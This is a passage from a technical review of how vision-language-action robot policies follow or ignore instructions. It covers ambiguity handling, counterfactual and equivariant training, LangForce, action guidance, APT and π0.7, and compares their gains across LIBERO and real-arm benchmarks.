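The improvement didn't extend much beyond directions. When the instruction specified which end of a carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on, the retrained models followed it in about half of their successful trials or fewer, which is no better than chance. In a third task, a transparent barrier blocked one side of the carrot and the instruction specified the open side. In every successful trial, the robot went over the barrier.

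A robot that ignores advice about its grip has made a goal error if the person cares which end of the carrot it touches, but not if they only want the carrot on the plate.

A demonstration shows how an action is done without describing it, but the robot still has to treat that detail as important. Li, Han and colleagues' robot copied the demonstrated grip much more reliably after training in which people handled the same object in different ways. With both instructions and demonstrations, the robots learned to follow a detail when the training data included labelled or demonstrated variations of it.

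### Ambiguous requests

When an instruction leaves out something the person cares about, a robot can sometimes correct the omission by asking. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without special guidance tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands, and often produce results the person didn't want. Asking questions brought the results closer to what people intended, although the system has not yet run on a robot in the real world.

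Systems that ask the user for clarification usually rely on a language model to plan before the robot moves. *Take That for Me* (2025) describes one called KnowNo, which asks the user a question when its planner is uncertain. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) covers scenes with several similar objects. Its system asks an easy-to-answer question about a visible feature that distinguishes them. It identified the right object in 88.5% of cases on a set of 120 scenes.

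That figure doesn't show how often the system asks needless questions when a request is already clear. A robot that asked about everything could do very well on ambiguous scenes and still be very annoying to use. *SG-CoT* (2026) guards against this by giving the robot a point on an ambiguous request only if it asks, and on a clear one only if it carries out the right actions. But a needless question and a bungled plan both score zero, so the measure doesn't give a rate of needless questions.

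Demonstrations can be ambiguous too. Yu and Mooney's experiments included demonstrations that left the container unclear and instructions that left the object unclear. A robot can also ask about a demonstration, much as one of de Haan and colleagues' methods consulted the expert.

### Errors removed and errors added

Two studies on the LIBERO benchmark allow a rough comparison between the errors language removes and the errors it adds, though no single experiment has measured both in the same robot. Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions, and Moskalenko and colleagues tested π0 with instructions that people had reworded. Because the models differ, small gaps between their results mean little.

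| LIBERO suite | Policy trained without instructions | π0 with people's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Object | 99.6 | 89.7 |
| Long | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 78.5 |

A language input may cause more errors than it prevents if the scene already shows which task is wanted and people phrase requests in their own way. But it prevents far more than it causes when the same scene allows ten tasks. Most kitchens allow many tasks, so on this evidence language reduces errors overall, compared with giving the robot no goal signal.

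The comparison with a shown goal is closer, because most of the failures above have a counterpart when the goal is shown, and several of these are about as serious. The last table compares them, using "Moved" to mean that showing the goal changes the form of the error without clearly making it rarer.

| Error | Effect of using words | Nearest equivalent for a shown goal | Evidence on the equivalent |
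|---|---|---|---|
| Robot can't tell which of several familiar tasks is wanted | Removed | None, if the picture or video is clear | Liu and colleagues found that even arbitrary task labels worked |
| Robot copies incidental details of a picture or video | Removed, since an instruction leaves them out | The error itself | Measured for distracting objects and for objects in new positions |
| Accurate words send the arm to a remembered place | Added | A picture that triggers a remembered movement | Robots reached for the position shown in a video, but no test isolated a remembered place |
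| New wording or irrelevant talk misleads the robot | Moved | A demonstration in another layout, or clutter in a goal image | Measured, with large losses after narrow training |
| Robot can't read the language | Added, though often no worse than no instruction | A human hand in place of a gripper | Measured: a large loss for BC-Z and almost none for Vid2Robot |
| Robot acts on an impossible request | Moved | A picture of an object that isn't there | Rates for blank videos, selected examples for missing objects |
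| Robot ignores how the person wants the task done | Moved | A demonstrated grip that the robot doesn't copy | Measured, with a much higher rate of copying after varied training |
| Request leaves out something the person cares about | Moved | A demonstration that doesn't show which details matter | Measured by Yu and Mooney, with each signal better in some cases |

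## What improves instruction following, and by how much

Attempts to fix these errors also test the three views. If a robot starts following its instructions after its designers change only the training data, the instructions must have stated the goal well enough. If a different change works with the same data, the data can't be the whole explanation. Neither result would show that words work better than pictures, because most teams have tested their fixes only on robots that take instructions.

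### Several instructions for one scene

The obvious remedy for a vision shortcut is to train on more than one task in each scene. In the example kitchen, some demonstrations would put the bowl in the drawer. Recording these takes time, so *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends existing data instead. For a scene already recorded with one instruction, it adds counterfactual labels, which are other instructions that someone could have given there, each with matching actions.

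The two VLAs compared differed only in whether their training included counterfactual labels. In navigation tests, the standard VLA, trained without them, largely ignored its instructions. It could still "move between the rows of chairs", because a robot that merely avoids collisions may end up there anyway, but it struggled to go to a particular object. In manipulation tests with distracting objects, where the robot could plausibly put something in a pot or on a cloth, the standard VLA often wavered between the two. The VLA trained with counterfactual labels consistently chose the right one and succeeded about twice as often. Both received the same instructions, so the wording doesn't explain the difference. The wavering suggests that the standard VLA could start either task and mainly lacked a way to choose between them.

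### Several scenes for one instruction

Counterfactual labels don't move anything in the scene, so a robot trained on them could still learn instruction-action binding, in which an instruction triggers a remembered movement. Chen and colleagues designed Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT) for that problem. It keeps the instruction the same and changes the scene. Each training pair has the form

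$$e = (\ell, s, s', a, a')$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $s$ and $s'$ are two scenes, and $a$ and $a'$ are the different actions that carry out the instruction in each. In the kitchen, the robot might see "put the bowl on the plate" once with the plate on the left and once with it on the right.

To make such pairs in LIBERO, the researchers mirrored a recorded scene, transformed the gripper's path to match, replayed it in the simulator and kept the result if the robot succeeded. On the Object suite, they first mirrored the scenes front to back, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. This mirroring changed the correct actions but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the camera image, so the policy had to learn different movements for scenes that looked almost the same. Mirroring left to right, or also shifting the objects, solved this.

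The method's other half is a change to the training procedure. The loss for a pair is the sum of two ordinary imitation losses, $L_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[L_\theta(s,\ell,a) + L_\theta(s',\ell,a')\right]$$

This only ensures that both halves of a pair affect the same update, so each update has to suit both scenes. It adds no new objective. The table shows π0.5's percentage success rates on LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects, averaged over three training runs. It separates the effect of the added scenes from that of the pairing.

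| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 12.7 | 36.3 |
| With added scenes | 72.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 29.5 | 56.1 |
| With added scenes, trained in pairs | 74.4 | 70.8 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 58.9 |

The added scenes account for about 20 of the 23 points. More demonstrations of the original kind didn't have this effect. As the training data grew from a quarter of LIBERO's demonstrations to all of them, with the same number of training steps, every score on moved objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below the score on familiar tasks.

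ECT did much less for tasks with a changed instruction, where the average rose from 21% to 28%. The details suggest why. When Chen and colleagues named a new destination in the Spatial suite, the robot wrongly completed the old placement in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. But when they named a different object, it still picked up the bowl. The training pairs had moved the destinations around, while every Spatial instruction still mentioned the bowl, so the robot had no reason to learn that the object's name mattered. It learned a distinction that the data contained and missed one that the data lacked, as the third view predicts. (The fall from 29 to 3 counts only the old mistake. The overall score on changed Spatial tasks hardly moved, so avoiding that mistake often didn't lead to success.)

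### The same number of real demonstrations

Adding scenes usually adds data, which could help on its own. To control for this, Chen and colleagues used 400 demonstrations on a real arm, either all on one layout or split across four layouts that required different movements for the same instruction.

| Training data | Familiar layout | New positions | Objects exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40/40 | 3/40 | 4/20 |
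| Four layouts | 37/40 | 30/40 | 12/14 |
| Four layouts, trained in pairs | 37/40 | 35/40 | 20/20 |

The rise from 3 to 30 successes is one of the largest effects of any remedy, and it required no extra demonstrations or new kind of goal signal. Pairing added five successes at new positions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the improvement may be in skill, since a robot trained on four layouts has practised reaching more places. The last column is better evidence about goals, because the objects traded places and the arm shouldn't have needed to reach anywhere new. The robot trained on one layout still failed in 16 of 20 trials. One of the four layouts was too similar to this test, so the researchers used separate models trained without that layout.

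Training may make poor use of data that already contains the right variety. CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot does five tasks in a row, already includes the same instructions in different scenes. Training π0.5 on these demonstrations in pairs raised the share of sequences it completed from 58% to 76%. Adding artificial scenes without pairing raised it only to 66%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the result suggests that how a policy is trained on its data matters as well as what the data contains.

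The same kind of remedy has worked for goals shown by video. Li, Han and colleagues' robot became much better at finding moved targets once its training videos showed different layouts. This is good evidence that the error is not specific to language instructions.

### Rewarding actions that fit the instruction

Recording new data is expensive, so several teams have tried to get more from what exists. Lian and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, which splits a policy into a part that depends only on the scene and a part that involves the instruction:

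$$\pi(a \mid s,\ell) = \frac{p(\ell \mid s,a)\;p(a \mid s)}{p(\ell \mid s)}$$

Here $p(a \mid s)$ is what a policy would do if it saw only the scene. Dividing by it and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s,\ell)}{p(a \mid s)} = \log p(\ell \mid s,a) - \log p(\ell \mid s)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction raises the probability of the action. The right side measures how much easier the instruction is to guess once the action is known. If the instruction has no effect on the policy's actions, both are zero. LangForce is designed to make this quantity large during training.

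Suppose that, judging from the look of the kitchen alone, the probability of using the plate is 0.9 and of using the drawer is 0.1. If an instruction to use the drawer raises its probability to 0.8, the log ratio is $\log_2(0.8/0.1) = 3$ bits. If an instruction to use the plate raises its probability to 0.95, the log ratio is only about 0.08 bits. The objective therefore gives most weight to the rare cases where the instruction and the habit conflict.

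To estimate both policies with one network, the researchers insert 64 learned tokens that collect information for the part that produces actions. The network reads its input in order, so tokens placed before the instruction can draw only on the image, while tokens placed after it can draw on both. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{scene}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}}$$

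with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{scene}}$ are the flow-matching losses with and without the instruction. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}}$ stands in for the log ratio, using how well the network predicts the instruction's words from the image and the tokens. When the robot is in use, it runs only the full version.

The stand-in is fairly loose because it uses the tokens placed before the instruction, which can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't in the image. Some of the benefit may therefore come from preserving the network's language ability. After robot training, an ordinary VLA produced gibberish when Lian and colleagues gave it a maths problem, while LangForce's network could still solve it.

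On the four SimplerEnv tasks, LangForce raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding only the extra tokens gave 57.5%, so the new objective accounts for about nine points of the gain. In a real-world test with 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in one scene, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120. With a block of an unfamiliar colour, successes rose from 2 to 9 out of 30, but π0.5 reached 7 without LangForce, so LangForce's lead over the stronger alternative was much smaller than its gain over the weak starting model.

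The information bound still applies. If every demonstration in a kitchen has the same instruction, the ratio gives no reward there. LangForce can make a policy give more weight to the few informative cases in its data, but it can't add more of them.

### Strengthening the instruction during use

Fang and colleagues leave the trained policy alone and change how the robot combines its predictions. At each step, they compute the action a policy would take with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and the one it would take from the scene alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. The robot then performs

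$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

CAG stands for counterfactual action guidance. With $\omega = 1$ the robot acts as usual, and a larger value amplifies the instruction's effect. For example, the robot might move its gripper 4 cm left, towards the plate, based on the scene alone, but only 1 cm left when told to use the drawer on the right. The instruction has shifted the movement 3 cm to the right. With $\omega = 1.5$ the shift becomes 4.5 cm, so the gripper moves 0.5 cm right, towards the drawer.

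The scene-only action can come from the same policy with its instruction deleted, but a separate policy trained without instructions gives better results. The table shows results with the separate policy on LIBERO-CF, the set of new tasks in familiar scenes. Figures are percentages of trials, before and after guidance.

| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
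|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 → 11.3 | 0.4 → 2.1 | 78.6 → 41.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 → 37.3 | 9.6 → 10.4 | 45.0 → 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 → 46.3 | 13.2 → 21.7 | 60.9 → 36.2 |

π0.5's grounding rate rose by 15.5 points without any new demonstrations of the requested tasks. The instruction must already have been pulling the arm in a useful direction in many trials, too weakly to overcome the habit. That is a point against the strictest form of the third view, since the data hadn't changed. But guidance was better at stopping the old task than at producing the new one. For π0.5, completions of the old task fell by about 25 points and completions of the new task rose by 8.5, so many of the prevented mistakes became other failures. The robot still touched the named object in fewer than half the trials.

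Too much guidance makes the arm less accurate, and guidance can't give the policy a skill it lacks. Running two policies roughly doubled memory use and raised the time to compute each sequence of actions from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

Fang and colleagues ran a test on a real arm that allows a direct comparison with extra data. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. The table totals their results for four alternative tasks, with ten trials each.

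| Demonstrations of each alternative | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/40 | 8/40 |
| One | 8/40 | 20/40 |
| Two | 22/40 | 30/40 |

Two demonstrations of a neglected task improved instruction following slightly more than one demonstration plus guidance. As in CoinRun, a few exceptions had a large effect. The model had broad robot training before fine-tuning and could probably already make most of the movements, so the extra examples may mainly have taught it that the scene allowed another task.

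The researchers also tried instead training a single policy with its instructions randomly deleted, so that it could supply both predictions. Its grounding rate on one group of tasks was 9.5%, compared with 39.3% for ordinary π0.5. Training without instructions seems to have strengthened the vision shortcut.

### Learning to move before learning the words

Xu and colleagues found a better use for training without instructions. In most VLAs, the vision-language network starts well trained, but the part that produces actions starts from random values. They argue that this part quickly learns to rely on visual shortcuts, and that its early errors damage the vision-language network's language ability.

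Their method, APT, trains the action part first. In stage one it learns from images and actions only, using half of the pretraining data, while the vision-language network stays fixed. This gives it the scene-only policy $p(a \mid s)$ in Bayes' rule. In stage two, the researchers insert new layers between the existing ones, let in the instruction and train everything together on all the data. Features from the vision-language network enter each layer of the action part through a gate:

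$$h_{\text{in}}^{(i+1)} = h_{\text{out}}^{(i)} + \sigma(w_i)\,\phi_i(s,\ell)$$

Here $h_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ is the output of layer $i$, $\phi_i$ is the features computed from the image and the instruction, and $\sigma(w_i)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of those features to add. This gate is meant to let language adjust what the action part has learned without overwriting it.

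The clearest evidence comes from a simulated pick-and-place test that compared one-stage and two-stage training of the same network design. The layouts, camera angles and instructions varied at random, so the robot couldn't succeed by repeating memorised movements. Two-stage training raised the success rate from 88% to 98% with familiar objects, from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects, and from 34% to 58% with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings. The larger gains on unfamiliar objects suggest that two-stage training preserved more of what the vision-language network had already learned. Two-stage training on the task's own data alone did worse on unfamiliar objects than two-stage training that also included large-scale pretraining.

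APT also did better than π0.5 on a real arm, succeeding in 17 of 20 trials with unfamiliar objects, compared with 11 for π0.5. The difference was more revealing when one instruction described two tasks, such as storing a tea bag in a box and then putting a pepper on a plate. Both models could follow the instructions for each task separately. When the instructions were combined, π0.5 nearly always failed, typically because it tried to put all the objects in the box. It was competently pursuing the wrong goal, which APT mostly avoided when every object was familiar from training.

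APT receives the same kind of instruction as other VLAs, and in the pick-and-place test the only difference was the order of training. This is the strongest evidence that instruction following depends on more than the training data. It isn't evidence that demonstrations work better than instructions, because if the problem was the starting condition of the action part, a policy given goal images might also benefit from the same order of training.

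### Comparing the gains

Results on LIBERO-PRO don't reliably rank the remedies, because reported scores for the baseline, π0.5, differ widely. Xu and colleagues report averages of 11% for π0.5, 14% for LangForce and 27% for APT over the tests with moved objects and changed tasks. Their scores for π0.5 include 0% or 1% on every set of changed tasks, which appear to come from the faulty original benchmark code. In Chen and colleagues' corrected tests, π0.5 averaged 26% over the same eight categories with no remedy, only one percentage point below APT's score.

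The choice of baseline also affects how strong or weak LangForce appears. It scored 48% on changed Spatial tasks, compared with a reported 1% for π0.5, but the unmodified GR00T-N1.7, which has a broadly similar design, scored 51% in the corrected test. Xu and colleagues found that LangForce did worse than π0.5 when objects moved, and suggested that relying more on language had made it rely less on vision. But GR00T-N1.7 did even worse than LangForce there, so the weakness may come from the underlying design.

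A safer comparison uses only results in which one team changed its own model, and asks what share of the failures each remedy removed.

| Remedy | Test | Success before and after | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layouts instead of one | Real arm, new positions | 8% → 75% | 73% |
| Two-stage training (APT) | Simulation, unfamiliar objects | 56% → 84% | 64% |
| Added scenes | LIBERO-PRO, moved objects | 36% → 56% | 31% |
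| LangForce's objective | SimplerEnv | 57.5% → 66.5% | 21% |
| Guidance for π0.5 | LIBERO-CF, new tasks | 13% → 22% | 10% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the table's order doesn't rank the methods. Guidance, for instance, was tested on tasks chosen because the robot had a strong habit to overcome, and it needed no further training of the policy it was correcting. The table also mixes two problems. The layout experiments kept the instruction and moved the objects, while LIBERO-CF kept the layout and changed the instruction. The improvements from varied layouts are large, but they don't show that a robot will follow an unexpected instruction. The small test on a real arm is more relevant to that question, and in it one or two extra demonstrations helped about as much as guidance.

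### Broader training and generated pictures

The remedies so far all target instruction following directly. π0.7 tests whether very broad training and richer prompts solve the problem without such a remedy. Ai and colleagues trained the model on many tasks, homes and types of robot, using written descriptions of both whole tasks and individual steps. Labels for each recording's speed, quality and mistakes let the model learn from poor attempts without imitating them by default. A quarter of the training examples also included pictures of how the scene looked a little later. The researchers randomly left out parts of this information so that the robot could work with whatever it was given.

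In four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data, π0.7 followed far more instructions than π0.5 or π0.6 when given sequences of three to six. All three models could handle ordinary requests such as "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did much better on unusual ones such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", and better still with generated pictures.

Two further tests gave the robot instructions that went against its training. In the first, Ai and colleagues asked it to put rubbish in a tub and dirty dishes in the bin, though in training it had always done the reverse. In the second, they asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though they had only collected demonstrations of moving food from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did significantly better than the earlier models on both. Words alone produced a clear improvement with the rubbish and dishes, but the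 generated pictures were critical to success with the microwave.

The paper plots these results but doesn't print the percentages. Sorting the rubbish and dishes is the better test of whether π0.7 adopted the requested goal, because of how the two tasks were scored. In the sorting task, the robot earned one point for each of 12 objects placed as instructed, so following the old habit would earn nothing. The microwave task had six points, four of them for opening and closing the two doors, and a robot trying to do the old task could earn those four without moving any food.

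These results make the failures on LIBERO look less like a permanent limit of language, but they don't show what caused the improvement, because π0.7 differs from its predecessors in data, labels and design. In one controlled experiment, removing the fifth of the robot data with the most diverse tasks hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth, which suggests that varied data helps. But those tasks, such as scooping rice into a cooker, test whether the robot can perform new skills more than whether it follows surprising instructions.

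It is also hard to tell how new any task is to a model trained on so much data. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 only partly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer from a single instruction, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. They found only two air fryer recordings of their own, plus some from a public dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that the public footage shows an arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. Ai and colleagues concede that they can't definitively separate seen from unseen tasks.

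The microwave result might seem to support showing a robot its goal. But nobody showed π0.7 anything. A separate image generator drew the pictures from the current camera view and the same written step that the robot received. If $G$ is the person's goal and $g$ is the generated picture, then $g$ depends on $G$ only through the instruction $\ell$, and therefore

$$I(G; g \mid s) \le I(G; \ell \mid s)$$

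The picture can't contain more information about what the person wants than the instruction did. So when the picture helps, the instruction had already specified the goal, and the policy had failed to turn the instruction into the right movements.

The generator had learned from large collections of web images and video, so it could draw a plate of food going into a fridge even though the robot had practised only taking one out. The policy then had the easier job of working out the movement that leads from the present view to one a few seconds away. Ai and colleagues observe that training with these pictures is much faster for this reason. Even a new task can be made up of familiar movements, such as reaching for a plate and setting it down.

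So the result supports having a person state the goal in words and a generator turn it into pictures, which the policy can act on more easily. It provides little evidence about whether people should supply pictures themselves. On the new short tasks, π0.7 did about equally well with words alone, so generated pictures are not always needed. If the generator drew the food going into the microwave because that is the usual direction, a policy that followed the picture perfectly would still do the wrong task.
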